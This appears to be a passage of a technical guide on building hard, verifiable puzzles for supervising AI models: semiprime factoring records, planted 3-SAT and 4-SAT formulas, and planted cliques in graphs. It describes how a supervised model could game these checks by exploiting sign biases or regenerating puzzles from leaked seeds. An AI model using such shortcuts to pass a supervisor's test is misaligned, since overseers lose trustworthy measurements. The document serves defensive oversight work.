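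| Semiprime | Bits | Who factored it | Time or computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 digits | about 195 | Stamm-Wilbrandt, home computer | 1 second |
| 79 digits | about 260 | same | 1 min 9 s |
| 100 digits | 330 | same | 7 min 42 s |
| 110 digits | 364 | same | 14 min 50 s |
| 120 digits | 397 | same | 57 min |
| 129 digits | 426 | same | 3 h 11 min |
| 140 digits | 463 | same | 11 h 5 min |
| RSA-240 | 795 | Boudot and five colleagues, December 2019 | about 900 core-years |
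| RSA-250 | 829 | the same team, February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | Eric Lu, 3 September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | Stephen Weis with Claude, 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

Factoring time depends heavily on the software. For 110 digits, msieve took 13 hours 44 minutes, 55 times as long as CADO-NFS. Msieve ran sequentially while CADO-NFS used all six cores, but that explains only part of the gap. A supervisor who tests a puzzle with only one program may badly overestimate its difficulty.

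A patient hobbyist with a good computer can now factor a 512-bit semiprime, the size used in the procedure above, though nobody could do it by hand. In 1999, factoring the 512-bit challenge number RSA-155 took a large team and a Cray supercomputer. Heinrichs and Januszewski, in *cuda-mpqs*, report factoring the same number entirely on graphics processors (GPUs) in July 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, used a desktop computer to factor 512-bit keys that the Netscape browser had trusted in 1999.

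Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factorisation of RSA-260 by posting one of its factors on X, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. Lu had adapted CADO-NFS to run on GPUs, with help from Devin, Cognition's software-engineering agent. The work used about 4,900 GPU-days of spare capacity, which Lu valued at around $400,000.

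The record lasted sixteen days. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of a number 34 bits longer. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude had adapted existing factoring software for GPUs and that the computation took ten days. In November Lu also factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896.

These records all used the *number field sieve*, the fastest published method for factoring large semiprimes on ordinary computers. Like Fermat's method, it finds two squares, but their difference can be any multiple of N. It builds the squares by combining many numbers that have only small prime factors. O'Donoghue and colleagues give its running time as exp((c + o(1)) (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)), where c = (64/9)^(1/3) ≈ 1.923 and o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as N grows. The exponent grows slightly faster than the cube root of the number of bits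 in N. This makes the method much faster than trying every possible factor, but its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of bits. Ignoring the o(1) term, going from 512 to 1024 bits multiplies the work by about 7 million, and going from 1024 to 2048 bits multiplies it by about a billion. Near the current record size, about 26 extra bits double the work.

On this basis, *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 1024-bit challenge number would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, which a large computing cluster could manage. A 2048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or roughly 10¹² GPU-years. These extrapolations ignore practical limits such as memory, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude. They also assume well-chosen primes; the ROCA attack on badly chosen ones reduced the work for a 2048-bit key to 141 processor-years.

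The estimates could also fall if someone finds a better method. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

Later in November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, citing several sources, said that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor in polynomial time on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies six AI-generated papers from Google Research as the rumour's likely origin. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, pointed out that the papers prove the number field sieve's running time without the unproven assumptions earlier analyses needed, but don't contain a faster algorithm. As of 1 December,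 *Is RSA broken?* still listed the 2048-bit challenge number as unfactored.

### A network trained to guess the factors

People designed the number field sieve, but a supervisor also needs to know whether a neural network could learn some other regularity in semiprimes that reveals their factors. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this with a *diffusion model*, which learns to restore missing parts of its data. Each training example was a string of bits containing N, p and q. The training program hid blocks of bits in p and q, and the network learned to restore them while all of N stayed visible. To factor a new number, the network starts with all of p and q hidden, fills in every bit, then repeatedly hides some of its guesses and fills them in again.

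The generator made new examples throughout training and left out every product in the test set, but the same primes could appear in both sets as factors of different products. The primes below 2^15 number only about 3,500 and make about 6.17 million products. With factors of that size, training went through the available products about 266 times. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure to the test factors helps the network.

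Even with this advantage, performance fell sharply as the numbers grew. For factors of up to 15 bits, a network with 325 million parameters solved 64.6% of the test numbers after 1,024 rounds of guessing and 87.6% after 16,384 rounds. Dividing by every odd number below 2^15 would solve all of them in at most 16,384 divisions. For 20-bit factors, the best result was 8.3%. For 34-bit factors, a network with 12 billion parameters solved none.

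The paper nevertheless reports factoring a 68-bit number, up from the 56 bits that an earlier diffusion model reached in 2023. It got there with help from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996. If a solver knows at least the first half of one factor's bits, Coppersmith's method recovers the rest in polynomial time by finding short vectors in a lattice. The network therefore needed only the first 18 of 34 bits. It made one guess for each of the 15,523 test numbers that really had 68 bits, and succeeded once:

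182990651592147505079 = 15850613929 × 11544704351

The paper's comparison with random guessing makes it hard to credit this success to learning. An untrained program can guess the larger factor at random from the range N allows and divide N by it to get the other. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate that such a program would average 0.62 successes on the same test, with a 46% chance of at least one. They accept that the single success doesn't show reliable 68-bit factoring, and it gives little reason to move the mark beyond 56 bits.

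The network had learned something about size, though. It got at least the first ten bits of a factor right for 189 numbers, compared with an expected 61 or so for random bits and about 152 for the untrained program. After the first four bits, each further bit roughly halved the number of correct guesses, as random guessing would.

*Beam search*, the method named in the paper's title, played no part in the 68-bit result. It decides the bits one at a time, starting with the most significant, keeps only the most promising partial answers, and uses arithmetic to rule some out. With N = 143 and four-bit factors, for example, a first bit of 0 would make p at most 7. Since q is at most 15, the product could not exceed 105, so the search drops that branch. For 16-bit factors, the widest search solved about 15.5% of the test numbers with a lightly trained network. For 28-bit factors, searches of every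 width solved none.

Each extra bit in the factors required about twice as many training steps to reach the same error, so the training needed grows exponentially with the length of the semiprime. The work of trial division grows at the same rate, and O'Donoghue and colleagues describe what the network does as a kind of learned brute-force search. Near the current record, the number field sieve's work doubles only with about every 13 extra bits in each factor.

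In the study, a program that cannot factor still gets about 73% of the bits right when the factors are partly hidden. It copies the visible bits, sets the last bit of each prime to 1, and uses simple multiplication and division to fill in bits of one factor from visible bits of the other. Networks trained on larger numbers levelled off at almost exactly this accuracy, so someone who looked only at the percentage of correct bits might have concluded that the networks were close to being able to factor.

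The study is fairly good evidence that semiprimes made from random primes have no easily learned shortcut for finding the whole factor. A regularity shared by semiprimes of every size should have shown up among the small ones, where training included most of the possible products many times. The evidence is weaker for large numbers, because training on 34-bit factors covered fewer than one in 100 million of the possible products.

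The result also doesn't apply to every true-or-false label. A label is a single bit, and a statement about the size or leading bits of a factor may be easy to guess even when the full factor is too hard to find. The network matched the first four bits of a factor in 51% of the 68-bit tests, compared with 23% for random guessing. The result doesn't cover faulty generators either. A network trained on ROCA's primes could have learned that they always leave a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11.

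The AI systems that helped set factoring records in 2026 did so by improving programs that run the number field sieve. If the supervised model can run code, the times in the table are a better guide to how hard a semiprime is to factor than the diffusion model's failures.

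## Making satisfiable formulas around a hidden assignment

The maker of a planted 3-SAT formula chooses hundreds or thousands of clauses knowing the hidden assignment, whereas making a semiprime takes a single multiplication. Each clause can therefore reveal a little about the assignment. One clause gives a solver almost nothing useful, but the solver can combine information from thousands of them. Much of the research on planted formulas has tried to remove this information, though most of the fixes have left a smaller amount in place.

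A supervisor who wants labels for formulas beyond the reach of solvers has to plant a solution, even though planting can leave traces. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest near a clause density m/n of about 4.27. Below that density nearly all of them have a solution, and above it nearly none do. Drawing random formulas near 4.27 and keeping the satisfiable ones would avoid traces, but someone would have to solve the formulas first. Balyo and Chrpa (2018) point out in *Using Algorithm Configuration Tools to Generate Hard SAT Benchmarks* that people usually filter with a solver and drop whatever it can't solve, so the remaining formulas are all ones that this solver can handle.

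### Naive planting and the majority vote

Naive planting, the simple recipe from the first section, discards only the random clauses that the hidden assignment violates. A clause on three given variables can have eight sign patterns, and the hidden assignment violates one. Here and below, a "true" literal is one that is true under the hidden assignment. Of the other seven patterns, three have one true literal, three have two, and one has three. In total, 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 of the 21 literals are true, so a literal agrees with the hidden assignment 4/7 of the time, or about 57%.

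A solver can use this planting bias by setting each variable to true if it appears plain more often than negated, and to false otherwise. Each variable appears about 3m/n times, so appearances that agree with the hidden assignment outnumber the rest by 3m/n × 1/7 on average, with a standard deviation of about √(3m/n). This majority vote therefore gives the correct value for a fraction of about Φ(√(3m/n) / 7) of the variables, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

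At m/n = 5.5, a variable appears about 16.5 times. The correct side leads by 2.4 on average with a standard deviation of 4.1, so the vote is right for roughly 72% of variables. At m/n = 50, a variable appears 150 times and the average lead is 21 with a standard deviation of 12, so the vote is right for roughly 96%. With 1,000 variables, the vote is right for all but one only when m/n reaches about 156.

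In a sparse formula, the vote alone doesn't give a solution, but it helps other methods find one. *WalkSAT* is a local search program that starts with a random assignment and repeatedly flips a variable in some violated clause, choosing the variable sometimes at random and sometimes greedily. Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues found in *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems* that even at the hardest density, WalkSAT's running time on naively planted formulas grew only as about n^1.58, and it easily handled 10,000 variables. The vote is a problem for a supervisor even without WalkSAT, because a feature that only counted signs would match about 72% of labels about single variables at m/n = 5.5.

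### Hiding an assignment and its opposite

In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore hide two solutions: a random assignment and its complement, which gives every variable the opposite value. The generator discards any clause whose literals are all true or all false under the random assignment. This leaves six sign patterns for a three-literal clause, and 9 of their 18 literals are true, so a majority vote over each variable's signs no longer favors the hidden assignment.

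This worked well against zChaff, a backtracking solver, which sets variables one after another and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. On formulas with 1,000 to 3,000 variables and m/n between 20 and 60, the two-solution formulas were almost as hard for zChaff as purely random, unsatisfiable ones. Naively planted formulas required between a hundred and a hundred thousand times fewer branchings. All three kinds were about equally hard for Satz, another backtracking solver, because it always tries "false" first, regardless of the vote.

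The repair was less successful against *survey propagation*, a method that repeatedly updates numerical estimates passed between clauses and variables until they settle. With 10,000 variables, survey propagation solved naively planted formulas up to m/n = 5.6 and two-solution formulas up to about 4.8, while on random formulas it fails at about 4.25.

WalkSAT needed far more flips on these formulas than on naive ones, and 100 million flips were no longer enough to solve formulas with 10,000 variables near m/n = 4.2. But its median running time still grew only polynomially, and Barthel and colleagues measured growth of about n^2.3 at the peak. The pulls of the two hidden solutions cancel only while the search is halfway between them. Once a few more variables happen to match one solution than the other, the clauses push neighbouring variables toward that solution too. Achlioptas and colleagues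 confirmed this by starting WalkSAT with 75% of the variables matching one hidden solution, and it solved the formulas almost as fast as naive ones.

### Weighting the clauses

*Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2005) returns to a single hidden assignment but makes clauses with many true literals rarer. It weights a clause with t true literals by q^t for some q below 1, whereas naive planting uses q = 1.

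The value of q that balances the literals follows from a short calculation. There are three patterns with one true literal, three with two and one with three, so the total weight is 3q + 3q² + q³. The weighted number of true literals is 3q + 6q² + 3q³. Balance requires this to be half of all the literals, or 3/2 times the total weight:

3q + 6q² + 3q³ = (3/2)(3q + 3q² + q³)

This simplifies to q² + q − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. About 57% of the clauses then have one true literal, 35% have two and 7% have three. The idea of balancing signs was older. *When Gravity Fails* describes a generator that Kask and Dechter had used by 1995, which balances each variable's plain and negated appearances.

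If q is smaller than 0.618, literals disagree with the hidden assignment more often than they agree. Jia and colleagues call these formulas deceptive. To see what a local search would encounter, they calculated how many solutions to expect at each distance from the hidden one. The expected number that match it on a fraction α of the variables is roughly f(α)^n, where

f(α) = [α^−α (1−α)^−(1−α)] × [1 − ((q(1−α) + α)³ − α³) / ((1+q)³ − 1)]^(m/n)

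The first bracket reflects how many assignments there are at that distance, and the second is the chance that a given one of them satisfies every clause. A random starting point has α close to 1/2. For q = 1, f rises as α increases past 1/2, so there are more solutions in the direction of the hidden one. At q = 0.618, the slope at 1/2 is zero. For smaller q, the slope is negative, and a greedy search drifts away from the hidden assignment.

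Jia and colleagues tested the formulas on three solvers, using medians over 49 trials for zChaff and WalkSAT:

- They ran zChaff with 200 variables at densities from 4 to 8, and with 50 to 300 variables at m/n = 5.5. Balanced formulas were about as hard as random ones, naive formulas were much easier, and deceptive formulas with q = 0.3 were somewhat harder.
- Survey propagation, with 10,000 variables, failed on balanced formulas at m/n = 4.25, just as it does on random ones.
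- They gave WalkSAT up to 100 million flips. At m/n = 5.5, with 50 to 600 variables, its time grew polynomially on naive and two-solution formulas but exponentially on balanced ones, and the exponential became much steeper as q fell. With only 200 variables, formulas with q = 0.4 were out of its reach above a density of about 5.

Deceptive formulas are hard only above a critical density that depends on q. Below it, there are other solutions far from the hidden one, and the misleading signs guide solvers to them. For q = 0.5, the calculation shows that these solutions have disappeared by a density of m/n = 5.6.

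Formulas designed to mislead the majority vote are a poor choice for trusted labels, however, because they fool only a solver that follows the vote. At q = 0.3 and m/n = 5.5, only 42% of literals are true under the hidden assignment, so the majority is wrong for about 73% of variables. A program that sides with the minority would be right for that 73%, slightly more than the ordinary vote achieves on naive formulas. A network trained on such formulas could easily learn to do the same.

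### Tests with newer solvers

The solvers in those experiments are more than twenty years old. Balyo and Chrpa repeated the test with newer ones, including the local search solver ProbSAT and Glucose, a backtracking solver that learns a new clause from each contradiction. They also used SMAC, which normally tunes solvers to run faster, to find clause weights and densities that made solvers run slower. Each search ran for up to 15 hours.

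Balyo and Chrpa then made ten formulas at each of 41 sizes, from 50 to 600 variables, and gave each solver ten minutes per formula. For two of the solvers, the table shows how many of the 410 formulas each one solved. The share of true literals follows from the weights they list.

| Formulas | m/n | True literals | Solved by ProbSAT | Solved by Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, near the threshold | about 4.27 | no planting | 410 | 284 |
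| Deceptive, q = 0.3 | 5.5 | 42% | 142 | 406 |
| Tuned against ProbSAT | 7.82 | 38% | 2 | 410 |
| Tuned against Glucose | 4.71 | 57% | 410 | 293 |
| Tuned against four solvers, restricted weights | 4.30 | 51% | 218 | 301 |

Glucose easily solved the formulas on which ProbSAT almost always failed. These formulas are also extremely biased. With 38% true literals at a density of 7.82, the vote is wrong for about 88% of variables, so reversing it reveals most of the solution. Anyone who measured hardness with local search alone would have chosen the worst formulas in the table.

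Balyo and Chrpa also tuned a solver, Spear, on formulas that SMAC had made hard for it. Spear then solved 289 formulas instead of 279, and they concluded that tuning didn't help much, though they call the result preliminary. Adjusting a solver's existing settings is a much weaker attack than training a network on thousands of solved examples, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could learn the bias.

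They report that a mix of clauses from Barthel and colleagues was easy for local search, which solved 409 of 410 formulas, but their version swaps the weights for clauses with one and three true literals. The swap makes 57% of literals true, as in naive planting, so the result isn't evidence that the original mix is easy.

### The bias in pairs of literals

Balanced formulas with q = 0.618 still contain a trace of the hidden assignment. When one or two of a clause's three literals are true, two picked at random are more likely to differ in truth value than to match. At q = 0.618, two literals from the same clause differ about 62% of the time, compared with 50% in a random formula. In the two-solution formulas they differ 67% of the time. No single literal reveals anything about the hidden assignment, but a guess about one variable gives a solver some information about the variables that share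 a clause with it, and the solver can pass such guesses along from clause to clause.

Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012), in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, worked out when this succeeds. They considered solvers that know the maker's clause weights and use them in *belief propagation*, a simpler relative of survey propagation, or in *simulated annealing*, a random search that gradually becomes stricter about violated clauses. For 3-SAT with balanced literals, their formula for the density above which such a solver finds the hidden solution easily reduces to

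m/n = 1 / (6c²)

where c is the chance that two literals of a clause match minus the chance that they differ. At q = 0.618, c is −0.236 and the density is 2.99. Random formulas with so few clauses are easy anyway, so Krzakala and colleagues concluded that balanced 3-SAT has no hard region for these methods. WalkSAT and zChaff struggled with it because they don't use the pairs. These conclusions come from methods of statistical physics that researchers widely trust but have not fully proved for this problem.

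The remedy is to bring c closer to zero by using more clauses with three true literals and fewer with two. Barthel and colleagues had already described all the balanced mixes. If p is the share of clauses with three true literals, balance requires a share of (1 − 4p)/2 with two and (1 + 2p)/2 with one, for p between 0 and 1/4. The two-solution formulas are the case p = 0. In their tests, WalkSAT's running time grew polynomially for small p, and they identified the hard formulas as those with p between 0.077 and 0.25 and m/n above 4.25.

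With these shares, c is (4p − 1)/3, and the pairs reveal the solution at a density of 1.5/(1 − 4p)². At p = 0.077 this density is 3.1, so formulas at the low end of Barthel and colleagues' range are easy for a solver that uses the weights. To avoid this near the satisfiability threshold, p has to be above about 0.10. At p = 0.2 the density is 37.5, so the hard region is wide, running from 4.27 to 37.5.

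Krzakala and colleagues use the term *quiet planting* in a strict sense, which physicists had developed earlier for problems such as colouring graphs. Planting is quiet in this sense if planted formulas almost always have any given property that random formulas almost always have. This can't hold above the satisfiability threshold, where planted formulas have a solution and random ones almost never do. A weaker form of quietness is still possible there, in which planted and random formulas differ but no test in a stated class can distinguish them.

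Longer clauses make this easier. In 4-SAT, where each clause has four literals, the weights q^t balance at q = 0.839. The satisfiability threshold is 9.93 clauses per variable, and the hidden solution stays hard to find up to 10.91. In 5-SAT, the hard region runs from 21.1 to 35.4.

### Distribution complexity

Single literals and pairs are the first two steps of a longer sequence. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2015), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, define the *distribution complexity* r of a planting method as the size of the smallest group of positions in a clause that shows any bias. Write y_i = −1 if the literal in position i is true and +1 if it is false. Then r is the smallest number for which some set S of r positions has

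E[∏_{i∈S} y_i] ≠ 0

where E is the average over the clauses that the generator makes. Anyone who looks at the truth values of fewer than r literals in a clause sees fair coin tosses. The table compares the planting methods for 3-SAT.

| Planting method | Clauses with 1, 2 and 3 true literals | True literals | Pairs that differ | r | Density at which pairs reveal the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
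| Naive | 43%, 43%, 14% | 57% | 57% | 1 | single literals already do |
| Assignment and its opposite | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% | 67% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Balanced, q = 0.618 | 57%, 35%, 7% | 50% | 62% | 2 | 2.99 |
| Barthel and colleagues' mix, p = 0.2 | 70%, 10%, 20% | 50% | 53% | 2 | 37.5 |
| Parity (XOR) clauses | 75%, 0%, 25% | 50% | 50% | 3 | never |

Feldman and colleagues proved how much r matters for *statistical-query algorithms*. Such an algorithm can examine the formula only by choosing a function of a single clause, such as "does x appear in it negated?", and receiving either the function's value on a random clause or its approximate average over all clauses. This class covers many standard methods, including most convex optimisation, simulated annealing and common statistical estimators.

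Suppose each query uses one fresh clause and returns one of L possible values. An algorithm then needs m queries, with m × L at least about (n / log n)^r, to tell planted clauses from purely random ones. If the answers are yes or no, it needs nearly n^r clauses. This falls to about n^(r/2) clauses when L is about n^(r/2), and Feldman and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the hidden assignment with about that many, apart from logarithmic factors.

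For r = 2, n^(r/2) is n, so the hidden solution can be found at some fixed density, as the formula for pairs also shows. For r = 3, the barrier is n^1.5 clauses, a density of about √n, which grows with the number of variables. Ignoring the constants and logarithms that the theorem leaves open, this density would be around 20 with 400 variables and around 100 with 10,000.

A satisfiable formula can have r = 3 without being a parity formula, but it needs clauses of four literals. Feldman and colleagues give a 4-SAT mix in which 37.5% of clauses have one true literal, 37.5% have two, 12.5% have three and 12.5% have four. On average, exactly two of a clause's four literals are true. Two literals in a clause match (both true or both false) as often as they differ, because the clauses with four true literals offset those with two true and two false. The first bias appears in groups of three literals,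 where an odd number are true 62.5% of the time.

The bound describes how difficulty grows with n, so it doesn't guarantee that a formula with 100 variables is hard, and a good backtracking solver may solve one quickly. It also doesn't cover algorithms that combine whole clauses exactly, such as Gaussian elimination.

### Formulas built from parity equations

If every clause has an odd number of true literals, each clause is also an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or c" gives a + b + c = 1, and "a or not-b or d" gives a + (1 + b) + d = 1, which simplifies to a + b + d = 0. Adding the two equations gives c + d = 1, so exactly one of c and d is true. *Gaussian elimination*, the school method of adding equations to remove variables, solves the whole system in time roughly proportional to n³.

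These are XOR formulas, and they have the largest possible r. Tests based on fewer than three literals detect only randomness, and methods that search step by step do badly on them. In *From spin glasses to hard satisfiable formulas*, Jia, Moore and Selman arranged such equations on a regular lattice. Survey propagation failed on formulas with as few as 25 variables, and WalkSAT could not solve one with 256 variables in 25 attempts of a billion flips each. Gaussian elimination would solve a system of that size almost instantly.

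A maker can defeat elimination by mixing in a small fraction of purely random clauses as noise. Feldman and colleagues note that this is enough to stop the known algebraic attacks, and they conjecture that no fast algorithm then succeeds with fewer than n^(r/2) clauses. They rephrased this conjecture after Applebaum and Lovett disproved an earlier version with a method that fixes some variables and then eliminates the rest. But random clauses also weaken the label, because in 3-SAT the hidden assignment violates one in eight of them. The maker no longer knows that the formula is satisfiable, only that nearly all its clauses can be satisfied together.

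Barthel and colleagues' mix adds noise without this drawback, because its clauses with two true literals break the parity rule but the hidden assignment still satisfies them. They conjectured that the hardest formulas have p close to 1/4, where such clauses are rare. Using so few is risky against a solver designed to exploit the recipe, because it can pick n clauses at random, assume that all of them are parity equations, solve the system and check the result against the formula. With 300 variables and 10% noise, a try succeeds with probability 0.9^300, or about 2 in 10^14. In the formulas that Balyo and Chrpa tuned against four solvers at once, only about 1.5% of the clauses have two true literals, so about one try in a hundred would succeed.

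### Planting several solutions

Except for the method that hides a pair of opposite assignments, all these methods hide one assignment. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that hides several, with any pattern of differences between them that the maker chooses. The maker could then be certain, for example, that a particular variable is not the same in every solution.

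Earlier generators pick a clause's variables and signs independently, and Ahmadi and colleagues show why that rules out most second solutions. Suppose only one of a clause's three literals is true under the hidden assignment. A second assignment that gives that literal's variable the opposite value but agrees on the other two violates the clause. A generator that combines variables and signs freely will eventually produce such a clause, so their method lets the signs depend on the clause's variables.

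A small case with three solutions in 3-SAT shows how this works:

1. Draw three variables x, y and z.
2. Check for each solution whether it gives x and y the same value. At least two of the three solutions must give the same answer to this question.
3. Choose the signs of x and y so that exactly one of the two literals is true under those two solutions. There are two ways to do this, and the generator picks one at random.
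4. Choose the sign of z so that exactly one of the literals for y and z is true under the third solution.

Each solution now makes at least one literal true, and each sign on its own is a fair coin toss, so r is 2.

The general method takes its groups of positions from a *linear code*, a set of bit strings designed so that any two differ in many places. If a code has 2^t strings of length k, and any two differ in at least r places, it gives clauses of k literals, up to 2^t − 1 hidden solutions and a distribution complexity of at least r. For example, the Hamming code with 16 strings of length 7 and at least 3 differences between any two allows 15 hidden solutions, with the barrier for statistical queries at about n^1.5 clauses. The code that repeats one bit k times gives ordinary XOR formulas with a single hidden solution.

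The method has the same weakness as XOR formulas, because every clause again obeys parity equations. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian elimination can solve their formulas and suggest adding a little noise. They report that the formulas were among the hardest used to test solvers in a US defence research programme. The statistical-query bounds don't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though a separate worst-case result in their paper does.

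### A recipe

For trusted labels, the 4-SAT mix from Feldman and colleagues is the best choice among these methods. It has no bias in single literals or pairs, and the hidden assignment satisfies every clause. It also resists elimination, because the best parity equations available hold only 62.5% of the time. The generator takes these steps:

1. Toss a coin for each of the n variables to get the hidden assignment.
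2. Draw four different variables at random and give each a random sign.
3. Count the true literals. Discard the clause if there are none. Otherwise keep it with probability 3/4 for one true literal, 1/2 for two, 1/4 for three and 1 for four.
4. Repeat until there are 11n clauses. On average the generator keeps half of its draws.

A density of 11 is just above the 4-SAT threshold of 9.93. At this density, a random formula with n variables has 2^n × (15/16)^(11n), or about 0.983^n, expected solutions. For 400 variables this is roughly 0.001, so a maker who also needs unsatisfiable formulas can draw random ones at the same density and rarely mislabel them. A much higher density would make the puzzles easier, because backtracking solvers would reach contradictions sooner and the remaining bias in groups of three would add up over more clauses. The weights q^t would be a mistake at a density of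 11, since they hide a 4-SAT solution only up to 10.91.

If the puzzles have to be in 3-SAT, Barthel and colleagues' mix with p = 0.2 is a reasonable substitute. The generator keeps a clause with probability 1 if the hidden assignment makes one of its literals true, 1/7 if it makes two true, and 6/7 if it makes all three true, up to a density of 5.5 clauses per variable. This is far below 37.5, where the pairs would reveal the solution. At a density of 5.5, the expected number of solutions to a random formula with 300 variables is only about 4 in a million. The 3-SAT mix has more experimental support than the 4-SAT mix, because Barthel and colleagues tested formulas of this family with WalkSAT, while the case for the 4-SAT mix is theoretical. With either mix, the maker should time both a local search solver and a backtracking solver on the finished formulas before relying on their difficulty.

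Lorenz and Wörz provide a free program, *concealSATgen*, that accepts such probabilities for clauses of any length. Its default settings produce naive planting, so the puzzle maker has to enter the probabilities explicitly. The program also prints the hidden solution in a comment at the top of each file and puts the random seed in the file's name. Both must be removed before a model sees the formula. The seed should also be long and secret, because otherwise a model that can run code could regenerate the puzzle and its answer.

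## Hiding cliques, colourings and cycles in graphs

A *graph* is a set of nodes with links between some pairs of them. A maker can hide several kinds of structure in one:

- a *clique*, which is a set of nodes that all link to one another
- a *colouring*, which gives every node one of q colours so that linked nodes always differ
- a *Hamiltonian cycle*, which is a closed route along the links that visits every node exactly once
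- an *isomorphism*, which is a renaming of the nodes that turns one graph into another.

All four are quick to check, and the first three are NP-hard to find in the worst case. For large cliques, nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of the right size, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Planted structures can be far easier to find, and each kind of planting changes the graph in a different detectable way.

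### Planting a clique

The maker tosses a coin for each pair of nodes to decide whether to link them, then picks k nodes at random and adds every missing link among them, which makes them a clique. This clique has to be larger than any that the coin tosses alone produce. A random graph with n nodes contains on average C(n,k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2) cliques of size k, because there are C(n,k) groups of k nodes and all k(k−1)/2 pairs in a group must be linked. With 1,000 nodes, this gives about 17 cliques of 15 nodes but only 0.03 of 16, so the largest natural clique usually has 15. The expected number of 20-node cliques is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the maker can safely label an ordinary random graph "no clique of 20" without searching it.

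A planted clique of 20 is the only clique of its size about 98% of the time. In most of the other cases, an outside node links to 19 of the members and can replace the twentieth. The maker can check for such a node very quickly.

Planting a clique leaves extra links in the graph. A group of 20 nodes has 190 pairs, and the coin tosses would have linked about half of them anyway, so planting adds about 95 links. The whole graph has about 249,750 links, with a standard deviation of about 353. If half the graphs have a planted clique, a program that only counts links can classify graphs as planted or not with about 55% accuracy. A clique of 50 nodes adds about 612 links, or 1.7 standard deviations, which raises the accuracy to 81%.

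Counting links may be the best fast test for small cliques in large graphs. In *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, Nagda and Raghavendra (2025) proved that if no fast test can reliably detect cliques much smaller than √n, then a fast test's accuracy on such cliques exceeds one half by at most about k²/(4√π n), which counting links achieves. They also described a modified generator that adjusts the planted graphs until simple counts match those of random graphs, then adds a little noise. Under the same assumption, a fast test's advantage on these graphs falls below n^−D, for any D the maker chooses in advance.

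### Degrees and eigenvalues

A node's *degree* is its number of links. In a random graph with 1,000 nodes, degrees average about 500 with a standard deviation of 16. Belonging to a 20-node clique gives a node 9.5 extra links on average, and belonging to a 50-node clique gives it 24.5, so many outsiders still have higher degrees than many members. Picking the nodes of highest degree recovers the clique exactly only when it has about 180 nodes or more. For large n, the clique size this method needs in an n-node graph grows like √(n log n), as Luděk Kučera observed in 1995.

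The *spectral method* detects smaller cliques by combining weak evidence from all the nodes. It writes the graph as a matrix with +1 for each linked pair and −1 for each unlinked pair. An *eigenvalue* is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction, called an eigenvector. In a random graph the signs mostly cancel, so the matrix stretches no direction by more than about 2√n, which is 63 for 1,000 nodes. A clique adds a block of +1s, which stretches the direction that points towards its members. Once the clique's size k exceeds √n, or about 32 here, the block produces an eigenvalue of roughly k + n/k, which is outside the random range. This eigenvalue is nearly 70 for a clique of 50 nodes, but a clique of 20 is too small to produce one outside the range.

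The eigenvector also has larger entries for clique members, so a program can use it to find them. Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov proved in 1998 that a version of this method recovers cliques of at least 10√n nodes in time proportional to n³. Kunisky and Mao (2026) review later improvements and add their own in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. A message-passing method from 2015 finds cliques down to about 0.61√n nodes. Kunisky and Mao's method counts small patterns of nodes, multiplying the +1s and −1s along each pattern, so that random patterns cancel while those inside the clique all contribute +1. It finds cliques down to 0.33√n nodes in time about n^2.37, or down to 0.076√n in time about n^4.2 when combined with guesses.

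A program that correctly guesses a few members can restrict the search to nodes that link to all of them. Each correct guess halves the rest of the graph but removes only one node from the clique. In the 1,000-node example, three members of the 20-node clique have about 140 common neighbours, 17 of which belong to the clique. The clique now stands out because 17 is larger than √140, which is about 12. About one in 18,000 of the graph's triangles lies inside the clique, so a program would need to examine roughly that many small graphs, which takes very little computer time.

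### Why smaller cliques seem hard

No known polynomial-time method finds hidden cliques whose size grows more slowly than √n, and researchers have proved that several broad classes of algorithm fail to find them. Kunisky and Mao list random walks that add and drop nodes, statistical-query algorithms, low-degree polynomials, and *sum-of-squares* relaxations, which replace the search with a series of increasingly precise convex optimisation problems. The sum-of-squares result is slightly weaker because it leaves a narrow gap just below √n. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) extends this result to graphs with several planted cliques.

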